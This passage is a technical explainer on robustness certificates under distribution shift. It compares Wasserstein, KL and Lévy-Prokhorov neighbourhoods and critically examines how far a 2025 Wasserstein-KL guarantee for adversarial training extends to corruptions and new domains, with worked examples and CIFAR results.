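# Robustness guarantees for corrupted data and new domains: what Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler neighbourhoods cover

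## Distribution shift, distances between distributions, and worst-case guarantees

Developers train a machine-learning model on a sample of data and usually test it on more data from the same source. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the model's training data and that of the data it receives in use. A distributionally robust guarantee, or certificate, is a proof that the model's average loss (a score of how wrong its predictions are) stays below some figure on every distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution. The set of distributions it covers is called a neighbourhood.

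Much of this mathematics entered machine learning through work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a model fail. Suppose a hospital buys a model for reading scans, with a certificate that nobody can push the error rate above 12% by changing each scan by less than some small amount. The bound also applies to changes that nobody intended, such as those caused by a worn sensor or a move to another hospital, if they are small in the sense that the proof uses. Fog can be a very large change in that sense for a driving system, even though nobody is attacking it.

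### Kinds of shift

A corruption, such as noise, blur, fog or a sensor fault, alters the inputs without anyone intending harm. In a corrupted medical scan, the pixel values change but the patient and the diagnosis stay the same. A change of domain replaces the source of the inputs, as when sketches take the place of photographs. Domain generalisation is the task of training on one or more source domains to do well on a domain absent from training. Reweighting of subgroups changes how common each type of case is, but not the cases within each type, as when a clinic starts to see more elderly patients. Finally, the relation between input and label can change. If doctors revise the definition of a disease, a scan that used to count as healthy may now count as ill.

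Real shifts mix these kinds. A second hospital may have a different scanner, older patients and different diagnostic habits, all at once. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) makes a coarser distinction, between local perturbations, such as small changes in image texture or sensor readings, and global ones, such as a change in the demographics of a population. This distinction is useful here because the standard distances between distributions differ in which of the two they capture.

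### Distances between distributions

Let P be the old distribution and Q the new one. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a long survey of the field, picture the two as piles of sand. A transport plan lists how much sand goes from each place z to each place z′ in order to turn one pile into the other, and d(z, z′) is the distance between the two places. The p-Wasserstein distance, for p of at least 1, is the cost of the cheapest plan:

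W_p(P, Q) = ( minimum over plans of the average of d(z, z′)^p )^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the average distance the sand travels. Larger values of p give more weight to long moves, and in the limit W_∞ depends only on the longest move. W_∞ is the smallest distance d such that some plan turns P into Q without moving any grain further than d.

How far a change moves an image depends on the choice of d. Brightening every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by 0.1 if d is the largest change in any single value. The same change moves it by about 38.8 if d is Euclidean distance, because all 150,528 values contribute.

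Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Aolaritei and colleagues point out that, in transport terms, it is also the smallest fraction of mass that has to move to turn P into Q, regardless of how far it moves.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is the average, over points drawn from Q, of log(Q(z)/P(z)). It compares the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same points, and it is infinite if Q has mass where P has none. It is also asymmetric, since the KL divergence of P from Q averages over points drawn from P and is infinite if P has mass where Q has none. Kuhn and colleagues therefore treat the two directions as separate neighbourhoods. If the KL divergence of Q from P is kept below a budget γ, Q can only reweight points that P already covers. If the budget applies to the KL divergence of P from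 Q instead, Q can also put mass on points that P doesn't cover.

The last distance, LP_ε, belongs to the Lévy-Prokhorov family and mixes both ideas:

LP_ε(P, Q) = minimum over plans of the fraction of mass that moves further than ε

At ε = 0, LP_ε is total variation. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that the neighbourhood LP_ε ≤ ρ consists exactly of the distributions that can arise in two steps, where first every point moves by up to ε and then a fraction ρ of the mass changes arbitrarily. The best transport plan from P to any distribution in the neighbourhood can be split in this way. The first step makes only the moves of length at most ε, while the rest of the mass stays in place, so the result is within ε of P in W_∞. The second step makes the longer moves, which involve at most a fraction ρ of the mass.

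### Three shifts of a two-point distribution

Suppose the training data has half its mass at 0 and half at 1. Shift A moves both points up by 0.1, as sensor drift might. Shift B keeps the points but changes their weights to 0.3 and 0.7. Shift C moves 10% of the total mass, taken equally from both points, to 5, which could happen if one reading in ten were faulty.

| | Shift A (drift) | Shift B (reweighting) | Shift C (faulty tenth) |
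|---|---|---|---|
| W_1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| W_∞ | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| KL of new from old | infinite | 0.082 | infinite |
| KL of old from new | infinite | 0.087 | 0.105 |
| LP_ε with ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In shift B, a fifth of the mass has to move from 0 to 1, a distance of 1, so W_1 is 0.2. The KL divergence of new from old is 0.3 ln(0.6) + 0.7 ln(1.4), or 0.082. In shift C, W_1 is 0.45, because 5% of the mass moves 5 units and 5% moves 4. W_∞ for shift C is 4, because another plan avoids the 5-unit move by taking the whole 10% from the point at 1 and refilling that point with 5% from 0. The total mass-weighted distance is still 0.45, and no mass moves more than 4 units.

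Which shifts in the table count as small depends heavily on the distance used. A certificate for all distributions within W_∞ = 0.1 covers only the drift, while one for all distributions within γ = 0.1, measured as KL of new from old, covers only the reweighting. The tiny drift has a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. A W_1 radius of 0.5 covers all three shifts, but it also includes a great many other distributions, and the guarantee has to hold for the worst of them.

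The KL values for shift A are infinite partly because the example uses exact points. If each point is replaced by a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same drift has a KL divergence of about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the divergence is about 50. KL can therefore give a finite value for a displacement, and that value depends on how spread out the old distribution was. But when the old distribution is a finite set of training images, any new distribution that includes an image outside the set has infinite divergence from it. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) objects for this reason that KL neighbourhoods leave out too many relevant distributions. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, raise the same objection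 for adversarial robustness and use neighbourhoods that combine transport and reweighting.

### The worst loss in a neighbourhood

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training sample. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) picks the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a neighbourhood of distributions. Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

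Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, give an example of how ERM and DRO differ. Training points are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A steady model has loss 1 everywhere, while a brittle model has loss 0 below 1 and loss 10 from 1 upwards. ERM picks the brittle model because no training point reaches the region where its loss is high. If the distribution can shift by a W_1 distance of up to 0.01, an adversary can move the top 14% of the mass up to 1, which raises the brittle model's worst-case average loss to about 1.4. DRO therefore picks the steady model, whose loss is still 1.

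An analyst can set a neighbourhood's radius to allow for sampling error or for a real difference between training and use. For sampling error, *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) treats a Wasserstein neighbourhood of the training sample as a confidence region for the distribution the sample came from. The required radius shrinks slowly as data accumulate. The paper cites a rate of N^(−1/(n+1)) for N samples with n features, so with nine features, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. A radius chosen this way does not protect against fog if the training images all show clear weather, however many there are. Allowing for a real difference between training and use requires a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows, which is the setting Birrell and Shen study.

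Finding the worst distribution looks hopeless at first, because a neighbourhood contains infinitely many of them. A duality theorem, which Lee and Raginsky credit to Gao and Kleywegt, turns the search into a minimisation over a single number λ. For a loss L and a neighbourhood W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε,

worst loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λε^p + average over z from P of sup over z′ of [ L(z′) − λ d(z, z′)^p ] }

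(The "sup" is the largest value, or the limit the values approach if no largest one exists.) For each training point z, an adversary looks for a replacement z′ with a high loss, subject to a penalty of λ per unit of transport cost. It is easy to check that every choice of λ gives a valid upper bound. For any Q in the neighbourhood, the average of L(z′) under the lowest-cost transport plan equals the average of [L(z′) − λ d(z, z′)^p] plus λ times the average transport cost. The first term is at most the average of the supremum over the training points, and the second is at most λε^p. The harder half of the theorem is that the bound with the best λ equals the worst-case average loss over the neighbourhood.

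In the two-point data, suppose that 0 means healthy and 1 means ill, and that a classifier puts its threshold at 0.5. It makes no errors, and each point is 0.5 from the threshold. An error counts as a loss of 1, and labels cannot change. With p = 1 and ε = 0.1, the expression to minimise is 0.1λ + max(0, 1 − 0.5λ), which reaches its smallest value, 0.2, at λ = 2. The adversary has enough budget to move 20% of the mass to the threshold. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, prove more generally that, for finite data and small budgets, the worst error rate exceeds the present one by ε divided by the smallest distance from any correctly classified point to misclassification.

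If the neighbourhood is instead W_∞ ≤ 0.1, the worst-case error rate is zero, because no point can move far enough to reach the threshold. Changing the distance therefore lowers the certified error rate from 20% to 0% for the same classifier and the same ε, so a value of ε means very little unless the distance is specified.

### Adversarial training as the W_∞ case

In adversarial training, developers replace each training input x with the input within distance ε of it that has the highest loss, keep the label y, and train on the result. They therefore minimise the average over (x, y) of the supremum of L(x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x. If labels don't change, this average equals the worst expected loss over all distributions within W_∞ distance ε of the training distribution. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) and *Adversarial flows* (2024) both contain versions of this result.

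Any distribution within W_∞ distance ε of the original can be reached by a transport plan that moves no input further than ε, so the loss at each input's new position is at most the highest loss within ε of where it started. Conversely, moving every input to the point within ε where the loss is highest produces a distribution that is also in the neighbourhood.

The dual formula gives the same result. Birrell and Shen write adversarial training as transport with a cost of zero for moves up to the permitted distance and infinity for longer moves. Multiplying this cost by any positive λ leaves it unchanged, so λ drops out of the supremum, and letting λ fall to zero removes the remaining term.

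The main theorem in *Better Safe Than Sorry* concerns an attacker who poisons the training data. If the poisoned and clean distributions are within ε of each other in W_∞, the adversarial loss on the poisoned data is an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the clean data. The proof doesn't depend on who changed the data or why, so if sensor wear moves no scan by more than ε and leaves every diagnosis unchanged, the adversarial certificate applies in full to the worn scanner.

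The words "no scan" are a problem because W_∞ depends on the largest distance any one image has to move. If fog obscures one image in a thousand, the distribution can fall outside the neighbourhood even though the other 999 have hardly changed. An LP_ε neighbourhood can still include that distribution because it lets a fraction ρ of the images change by any amount.

### A bound from the smoothness of the loss

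There is a second route to a guarantee, which needs no search for adversarial inputs. Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant K, meaning that |L(z) − L(z′)| is never more than K times d(z, z′). Then

|average loss under Q − average loss under P| ≤ K · W_1(P, Q)

To prove this, we can write the difference between the two averages as the average of L(z′) − L(z) under any transport plan. The size of this average is at most K times the average distance moved. This holds for every plan, including the one that moves the least on average, whose average distance is W_1.

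The bound is exact for the two-point data when the loss is L(z) = z, so that K = 1. The average loss starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.6 under the drift, 0.7 under the reweighting and 0.95 under the faulty tenth. These increases of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45 equal the three W_1 distances in the table. Kuhn and colleagues report that adding K times the radius to the ordinary loss gives the exact worst case for distributionally robust logistic regression and for many other linear models. Lee and Raginsky limit how pessimistic the worst case can be by showing that the worst loss over a Wasserstein neighbourhood of radius ε exceeds the loss on any member by at most 2Kε.

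This bound covers drift, reweighting and outliers together, but it is useful to the hospital only if the Lipschitz constant K is small enough. If a loss runs from 0 to 1 and K is 50, a drift of 0.1 permits an increase of 5. The bound is then vacuous, because the loss can't rise by more than 1. The error rate is the average of a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant. The argument can therefore bound the error rate only through a smoother loss that lies above this one.

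### What it costs to change a label

Each data point z is a pair, an input x and a label y, so d must assign a value to changing y. Lee and Raginsky set this value to 1 in one of their examples, so their neighbourhood includes distributions in which some inputs have new labels. Work on adversarial examples usually makes the value infinite, as in Birrell and Shen and in Ho-Nguyen and Wright. Any plan that changes the label on a positive fraction of the mass then has infinite transport cost, so the neighbourhood contains only distributions that can be reached by moving inputs with their labels attached.

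Suppose the hospital adopts new criteria and reclassifies a fifth of its healthy patients as ill, while the images stay the same. In the two-point data, the share of ill patients rises from 50% to 60%. Moving inputs cannot raise this share, so the new distribution is infinitely far from the old one and no finite ε covers it. The same is true of shift B once the points carry labels. The change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.7 then means that illness has become more common, so the distance goes from 0.2 to infinity. An ordinary adversarial certificate therefore does not cover a second hospital with a higher share of sick patients, even if the scanners are identical.

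An infinite penalty on changing labels still allows the relation between inputs and labels to change when the overall share of each label stays the same. Suppose the two labels are swapped completely, so that input 0 means ill and input 1 means healthy. A transport plan can reproduce this by moving the healthy cases from 0 to 1 and the ill cases from 1 to 0, each a distance of 1. A W_∞ radius below 1 excludes the swap, but a W_1 radius of 0.1 allows a version in which a tenth of each group changes places. The penalty therefore forbids only relabelling an input in place. The relation can still change if cases move to inputs associated with the other class, and the radius limits those moves.

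Lee and Raginsky apply their theory to domain adaptation, where some data from the new domain are available. They assume that an unknown transformation has changed the inputs but not the probability of each label given the input. One can then estimate the Wasserstein distance between the two domains from unlabelled samples, which are easy to collect. If the assumption is false, one cannot tell from the estimate. For example, the estimated distance between two hospitals with identical scans but different diagnostic criteria would be zero.

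### Three questions for any certificate

A robustness guarantee applies only if the real shift lies inside its neighbourhood. The proof assumes this, so someone has to justify it separately, either by measuring the shift or by arguing from the physics of the sensor that it cannot exceed the neighbourhood's radius ε. Measurement is not possible for a domain that nobody has seen yet.

The bound must also be low enough to be informative. A cap of 12% on the error rate might decide whether a hospital uses a model, whereas every model satisfies a cap of 100%. A larger ε makes it more plausible that the neighbourhood contains the real shift, but it also raises the worst-case error.

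The bound may be hard to compute. Kuhn and colleagues note that computing W_2 between a continuous distribution and one with just two points is already #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. The supremum in the dual formula is also hard to compute for neural networks, because their loss can have many separate peaks. If a program searches for a damaging z′ and finds none, one may still exist. A certificate therefore needs an upper bound on the loss at every z′ within reach, including those that no search has tried.

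## The Wasserstein-KL guarantee and its extension beyond adversarial examples

Developers have only a finite sample P_n from the distribution P, so a certificate has to allow for the gap between the sample and P as well as any shift between training and use. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a neighbourhood with a separate budget for each. Most of the paper concerns adversarial examples, but an appendix extends the guarantee to corruptions and domain generalisation.

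The paper starts from the problem of robust overfitting. During adversarial training, a network's accuracy on attacked test images rises and then falls, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network). Liu and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained with Wasserstein DRO. They attribute it mainly to sampling error, which a transport budget chosen to match an attack doesn't account for.

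### Separate budgets for movement and weight

Take a transport budget ε and a KL budget γ. The neighbourhood of the sample contains every distribution Q for which some intermediate distribution P′ satisfies

W_p(P_n, P′) ≤ ε and KL(P′ ‖ Q) ≤ γ

Here KL(P′ ‖ Q) is the KL divergence of P′ from Q. An adversary can move the sample's points by a W_p distance of up to ε, and can then change the probabilities of points until the KL divergence reaches γ. The limit ε accounts for attacks, and γ accounts for sampling error. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) had already built a similar neighbourhood in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, with LP_ε in place of W_p.

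KL suits sampling error because it measures how unlikely a sample is. The chance that n points drawn from Q look like P′ is roughly e^(−n·KL(P′ ‖ Q)). For a fair coin that lands heads in 60% of 1,000 tosses, the divergence is about 0.02, so the chance is at most about e^(−20), or two in a billion.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. If one patient in a thousand has a rare disease, a sample of 500 patients will miss it about six times in ten. A neighbourhood that allows for sampling error must therefore let Q contain cases that the sample lacks. A limit on KL(P′ ‖ Q) permits this, but a limit on KL(Q ‖ P′) does not.

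The same property gives the adversary a lot of freedom. Suppose Q keeps a fraction 1 − a of P′ and puts the remaining a on points where P′ has no mass. At every point of P′ the ratio P′(z)/Q(z) is 1/(1 − a), so the divergence is −log(1 − a), which is within the budget whenever

a ≤ 1 − e^(−γ)

At γ = 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues use by default, this is 9.5% of the mass. The adversary can spend it on a fogged street, a pencil sketch or a scan with the wrong label, because the KL step takes no account of distance. The certified loss is therefore at least

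e^(−γ) · (worst loss after transport) + (1 − e^(−γ)) · (highest loss anywhere)

If a classifier misclassifies at least one possible input, its certified error rate is at least 9.5%, even if it makes no errors within reach of its training data.

When the classifier already makes errors, the adversary gains more by raising their weight. The earlier two-point classifier, with its threshold at 0.5, has a worst-case error rate of 20% under a W_1 budget of 0.1. Adding γ = 0.1 raises the certified error rate to about 41%, the largest q for which 0.2 log(0.2/q) + 0.8 log(0.8/(1 − q)) is at most 0.1.

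A KL term can also limit a Wasserstein adversary. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026), which proposes a planning method for rare disasters, adds a KL term to do this. With Wasserstein distance alone, the worst-case probability of an extreme event rises from 1% in the data to 8.5%, but with the KL term it rises only to 4.79%. In the neighbourhood of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the KL step only adds to what the adversary can do. At γ = 0.1, this step can raise the probability of an event from 1% to about 13% without moving any data points.

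### From the sample to the true distribution

Theorem 3 bounds the loss on P itself, before any attack. Let diam be the largest distance between two points in the data space, and let

δ = (ε / (diam + 1))^p

Let m be the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the data space. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−γn)·(4/δ)^m over the draw of n training points,

average loss under P ≤ worst loss over the neighbourhood with budgets ε and γ

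and this holds for every model at once. The number of parameters in the network doesn't appear, and the loss needs no Lipschitz constant.

The proof shows that P itself probably lies in the neighbourhood. A sample is bad if P lies outside the neighbourhood, meaning that no P′ is both within ε of the sample and within KL budget γ of P. The argument has four steps.

1. Cover the set of bad samples with small balls of distributions. The distance for these balls is the classical Lévy-Prokhorov distance, in which two distributions are within δ of each other if some transport plan moves all but a fraction δ of the mass by at most δ.
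2. Show that every distribution P′ in these balls has KL(P′ ‖ P) above γ. Such a P′ is within δ of some bad sample, so a plan between them moves most of the mass by at most δ and the rest by at most diam. That makes the W_p distance at most (diam + 1)·δ^(1/p), which equals ε. If P′ were also within the KL budget, the sample would not be bad.
3. Apply a standard result from large deviations theory, the study of how quickly the probability of unusual samples falls as n grows. It implies that the sample lands in any one of these balls with probability at most e^(−γn).
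4. Multiply by the number of balls, which is at most (4/δ)^m.

Theorem 5 adds an attack at test time. Suppose an attacker may move every test input by up to ε. For any extra transport budget σ > 0, now with δ = (σ/(diam + 1))^p, the same probability applies to the statement

average over z from P of max L(z′) within ε of z ≤ worst loss over the neighbourhood with budgets ε + σ and γ

By the argument for Theorem 3, some P′ lies within σ of the sample and within KL budget γ of P. The attack moves each point of P by at most ε. Applying the same moves to P′ gives a distribution within ε of P′, and so within ε + σ of the sample. Applying the same moves to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them, so the moved P′ is still within γ of the attacked P. The attacked P is therefore in the larger neighbourhood. Liu and colleagues get this exchange of steps from a lemma by Bennouna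 and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues also study training as a game between a learner who picks a model and an adversary who picks a distribution. If mild continuity conditions hold and the set of possible parameters is closed and bounded, there is a model with the smallest worst-case loss. If the loss is also convex in the parameters, it makes no difference which player moves first. Neural networks generally lack that convexity, so only the first result, which assumes the learner moves first, applies to them.

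### From adversarial examples to corruptions and new domains

Liu and colleagues remark in the main text that their result is "also applicable to general out-of-distribution shifts such as domain generalization". Theorem 18 in the appendix supports this by replacing the attacked distribution with any test distribution Q that satisfies LP_ε(P, Q) = 0.

This is the same as saying that W_∞(P, Q) is at most ε. Theorem 18 then follows from Theorem 5 in two lines:

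average loss under Q ≤ average over z from P of max L(z′) within ε of z

≤ worst loss over the neighbourhood with budgets ε + σ and γ

The first line is the bound that links W_∞ to adversarial training, and the second is Theorem 5.

So Theorem 18 covers only distributions that an attacker in Theorem 5 could already have produced. The result is correct and applies to a worn scanner that changes every image by at most ε. But the proof contains nothing specific to corruptions or new domains, and users have to show for themselves that a real shift satisfies W_∞ ≤ ε. Of the three shifts in the two-point example, only the drift meets the condition at ε = 0.1.

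Domain generalisation fits the condition particularly badly. Liu and colleagues train mostly with a budget of 8/255, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and measure distance by the largest change in any one colour value. If a sketch replaces a dark object in a photograph with white paper, some values change by nearly 1. A new domain may also have a different share of each label, and moving inputs alone cannot produce that difference.

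The bound can also be loose for shifts it does cover. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) notes that, for finite p, an adversary limited by W_p distance is strictly stronger than one who must keep every point within the same distance. Theorem 18 assumes the weaker adversary but bounds the loss using the stronger one. In the two-point example, no distribution within W_∞ distance 0.1 causes any errors, but the certified error rate with p = 1 and γ = 0.1 is 41%, even before adding σ.

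The KL budget offers a more promising way to cover some corruptions, although the appendix doesn't use it. Suppose fog strikes a fraction a of images at random and changes them arbitrarily. The new distribution Q then has at least 1 − a times the old probability at every point, so log(P′(z)/Q(z)) is at most log(P′(z)/P(z)) − log(1 − a). Averaging over P′ gives

KL(P′ ‖ Q) ≤ γ − log(1 − a)

Raising the KL budget by −log(1 − a) therefore keeps Q inside the neighbourhood. The increase is about 0.001 if fog affects one image in a thousand, and 0.105 if it affects one in ten. The argument fails if fog affects every image, or always affects the same kind of image, because Q then has no mass at some points where P had plenty.

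### Shifts that are small only on average

The proof of Theorem 5 doesn't show that the transport budget covers every test distribution Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε, even though the neighbourhood uses W_p. This is because the proof applies the moves that turn P into Q to a different distribution P′, which may give more weight to the points that move furthest.

For example, suppose 10% of a hospital's scans come from an old machine and 90% from a new one. A fault changes every scan from the old machine, and the original scans, the changed scans and the new machine's scans are all a distance of 1 apart. W_1(P, Q) is then 0.1. If scans from the old machine happen to make up 25% of the training sample, the KL divergence of the sample from P is 0.25 log(2.5) + 0.75 log(0.75/0.9), or 0.092, which is within a KL budget of 0.1.

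Q has no mass at the old position, so any P′ with a finite KL(P′ ‖ Q) must have none there either. The adversary has to move all 25% of the sample by a distance of 1, which requires a transport budget of 0.25. The available budget is 0.1 + σ, so Q is outside the neighbourhood unless σ is at least 0.15. Such a lopsided sample would be very unlikely with 1,000 scans, but the two budgets don't rule it out, so a proof that relies only on them has to allow for it.

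Under the W_∞ condition the problem disappears, because no point moves further than ε and changing the weights can't raise the longest move.

A version of the guarantee for average shifts follows from Liu and colleagues' tools with a larger transport budget, though they do not prove it. Let c(z) be the average of d(z, z′)^p over the points z′ to which the optimal transport plan from P to Q moves z.

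1. The average of c(z) under P is at most ε^p, because W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε.
2. Since c(z) lies between 0 and diam^p, its average under P′ exceeds its average under P by at most diam^p times the total variation distance between P′ and P.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, which Liu and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, that total variation distance is at most √(γ/2).
4. Applying the same moves to P′ therefore gives a distribution within (ε^p + diam^p·√(γ/2))^(1/p) of P′. Its KL divergence from Q is still at most γ, as in Theorem 5.

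Adding the distance σ between the sample and P′ gives the repaired transport budget:

σ + (ε^p + diam^p·√(γ/2))^(1/p)

With p = 1, diam = 1 and ε = γ = 0.1, this is about 0.32 + σ instead of 0.1 + σ. Pinsker's inequality is a little loose, and solving for the worst reweighting directly lowers 0.32 to about 0.26. The old machine example requires 0.25, so one can't do much better. With p = 2, the formula gives 0.48 + σ.

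With σ left out, a transport budget of 0.32 raises the two-point classifier's certified error rate from 41% to about 83%. A user who knows only the average size of a corruption gets a much weaker guarantee than one who can cap the change to every image.

### How much data the theorem needs

The probability in these theorems is above zero only if

γ > m·log(4/δ)/n

In one dimension this is a reasonable demand. Suppose the data lie between 0 and 1, with p = 1, a transport budget of 0.1 and n = 1,000. (The budget that sets δ is ε in Theorem 3 and σ in Theorems 5 and 18.) Then δ is 0.05 and ten balls cover the interval, so γ must exceed 10·log(80)/1,000, or about 0.044. Requiring 95% confidence raises this threshold only to 0.047. With p = 2, however, δ falls to 0.0025 and the threshold rises to about 1.5. With γ that large, the adversary can put 77% of the mass anywhere.

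The number of balls grows exponentially with dimension. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. They cite estimates of about 13 dimensions for MNIST (handwritten digits), about 26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and 26 to 43 for ImageNet (a much larger image collection). They argue that this intrinsic dimension can replace the pixel count in the bound, and that this makes the condition more practical.

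Thirteen dimensions are still far too many for a useful certificate. If the digits filled a 13-dimensional unit cube, and distance were the largest change in any coordinate, covering the cube with balls of radius δ = 0.05 would take 10^13 balls. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so γ would have to exceed about 7 × 10^8. The adversary could then put almost all the mass on the worst point, which makes the certificate vacuous. Lowering the threshold for γ to 0.1 would take about 440 trillion images.

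The problem doesn't depend on the cube, which is only a crude model of a set of digits. Suppose every two training images differ by more than 2δ. A ball of radius δ can then contain at most one of them, so m is at least n and the threshold for γ is at least log(4/δ). At that value e^(−γ) equals δ/4, so the adversary can put all but a fraction δ/4 of the mass anywhere, which is 98.75% when δ = 0.05. Almost any two photographs differ by more than 0.1 in at least one colour value, so the condition fails for ordinary image collections at this scale, whatever their intrinsic dimension. At γ = 0.1 the condition would require an average of about 44 training images per ball, or dozens of near-copies of every possible image.

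The treatment of labels makes matters worse. To stop the adversary from relabelling inputs during transport, Liu and colleagues add a very large cost M for changing a label. But M also increases the diameter, which makes δ smaller. On the same interval from 0 to 1, now with two labels and M = 100, a transport budget of 0.1 still allows one label in a thousand to change, yet the threshold for γ rises from 0.044 to about 8.5. This increase is probably an artefact of the proof, and a proof that handled labels separately might avoid it.

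The theorem gives no guarantee for an image classifier with γ = 0.1 at the sample sizes in these experiments. A network trained this way may still perform well, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and networks often do well where no useful bound is available.

### The loss that training computes

Even with enough data, a developer would need to know the worst loss over the neighbourhood. Liu and colleagues derive a dual formula for it, with two new variables β and η alongside λ:

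worst loss = minimum over λ, β ≥ 0 and η ≥ max L of { λε^p + average over z from P_n of sup over z′ of [ β log(β/(η − L(z′))) + (γ − 1)β + η − λ d(z, z′)^p ] }

The variable λ sets the penalty for transport, as in ordinary Wasserstein DRO, while β and η handle the KL step. But η must be at least the highest loss anywhere in the data space, which nobody knows how to compute for a typical neural network.

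Liu and colleagues call the exact problem intractable and train on an approximation. For each image in a batch, the algorithm uses gradients to search for a nearby image with a high loss, subject to a penalty λ on distance. It adjusts λ to keep the average penalised distance close to ε. It then weights the images it has found to maximise the weighted loss within the KL budget. For example, in a batch of ten images with one error, γ = 0.1 lets the weight of that error rise from 10% to about 28%.

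As long as the search stays within the transport budget, the reweighted images form one distribution in the neighbourhood, so their loss can't exceed the worst case. Their loss may be well below that limit, partly because a gradient search can miss the most damaging inputs. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out that the exact worst-case error rate, even without a KL step, depends on how much probability mass can reach misclassified inputs within the budget. Calculating this rate for a network requires knowing how far each image is from the nearest misclassified input.

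The weights also apply only to images in the batch, whereas the real adversary can put up to 9.5% of the probability mass on the worst point anywhere. Bennouna and colleagues' exact formula for their neighbourhood has a separate term for this point, and in training they replace the point with the worst image in the batch. Liu and colleagues' approximation has no such term. When the search finds no errors in a batch, the reweighted error rate is zero, but the true worst-case error rate is at least 9.5% if any input can be misclassified.

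According to the paper's abstract, the test loss under attack is, with high probability, no higher than the training loss. This guarantee holds when the training loss is the exact worst-case loss. The algorithm normally computes a smaller value, so the theorem doesn't rule out a test loss above that value.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The experiments test whether this training reduces robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard network, for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They compared their method with standard adversarial training, a Wasserstein method by Bui and colleagues, and Bennouna and colleagues' holistic robust training. The attack in the main comparison takes ten gradient steps and changes each colour value by at most 8/255. The figures are percentages of test images that the network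 classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Unattacked | Attacked, end of training | Attacked, best point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: adversarial | 84.80 | 45.16 | 52.91 |
| CIFAR-10: Wasserstein | 83.87 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| CIFAR-10: holistic robust | 83.95 | 47.32 | 51.23 |
| CIFAR-10: Wasserstein-KL | 83.34 | 48.58 | 51.95 |
| CIFAR-100: adversarial | 57.42 | 21.87 | 29.37 |
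| CIFAR-100: Wasserstein | 56.20 | 22.07 | 29.35 |
| CIFAR-100: holistic robust | 56.69 | 21.15 | 28.35 |
| CIFAR-100: Wasserstein-KL | 56.71 | 23.09 | 28.95 |

The Wasserstein-KL method loses less accuracy under attack late in training than adversarial training does. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy falls by 3.36 points from its peak, compared with 7.75 for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it still falls by 5.86 points.

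The Wasserstein-KL method loses its advantage if developers stop training each model at its best point. Both adversarial training and the Wasserstein method then beat it on both datasets, and they also beat it on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, WideResNet28-10. On that network, the Wasserstein-KL method finishes training at 51.26%, ahead of the Wasserstein method at 49.01%, but its best result is 53.87%, compared with 55.82% for the Wasserstein method.

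Bennouna and colleagues argue that early stopping may be unreliable in practice because accuracy changes steeply around its peak. But when they replicated an earlier experiment, early stopping came within 0.2 points of the best result, which somewhat weakens their argument.

The results under stronger attacks are similar. Under AutoAttack, which combines four attack methods, the Wasserstein-KL network keeps 44.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 42.81% for the Wasserstein method and 41.62% for adversarial training. At 4/255, its lead over adversarial training shrinks to 0.58 percentage points.

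Liu and colleagues also tested the advice, drawn from Theorem 5, to train with a larger budget than expected in use. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255 increased the network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 44.06% to 46.87%, but lowered its accuracy on unattacked images from 83.34% to 76.33%. Adversarial training without a KL step gained a similar amount under attack, from 41.62% to 44.48%, so the improvement is weak evidence for the theorem in particular.

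A larger KL budget also lowers accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, from 84.8% at γ = 0 to 80.4% at γ = 0.2, which is why Liu and colleagues settled on γ = 0.1. Each pass through the data takes 12.7% longer with their method than with adversarial training.

All these figures are measured accuracies, and the paper gives no value for the certified bound. Every attack starts from CIFAR test images and changes each colour value by at most 12/255. Liu and colleagues did not test on images with fog, blur or sensor noise, or on images from another source, so their claim about corruptions and new domains rests on Theorem 18 alone.

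## Bounds that control the loss rather than the whole distribution

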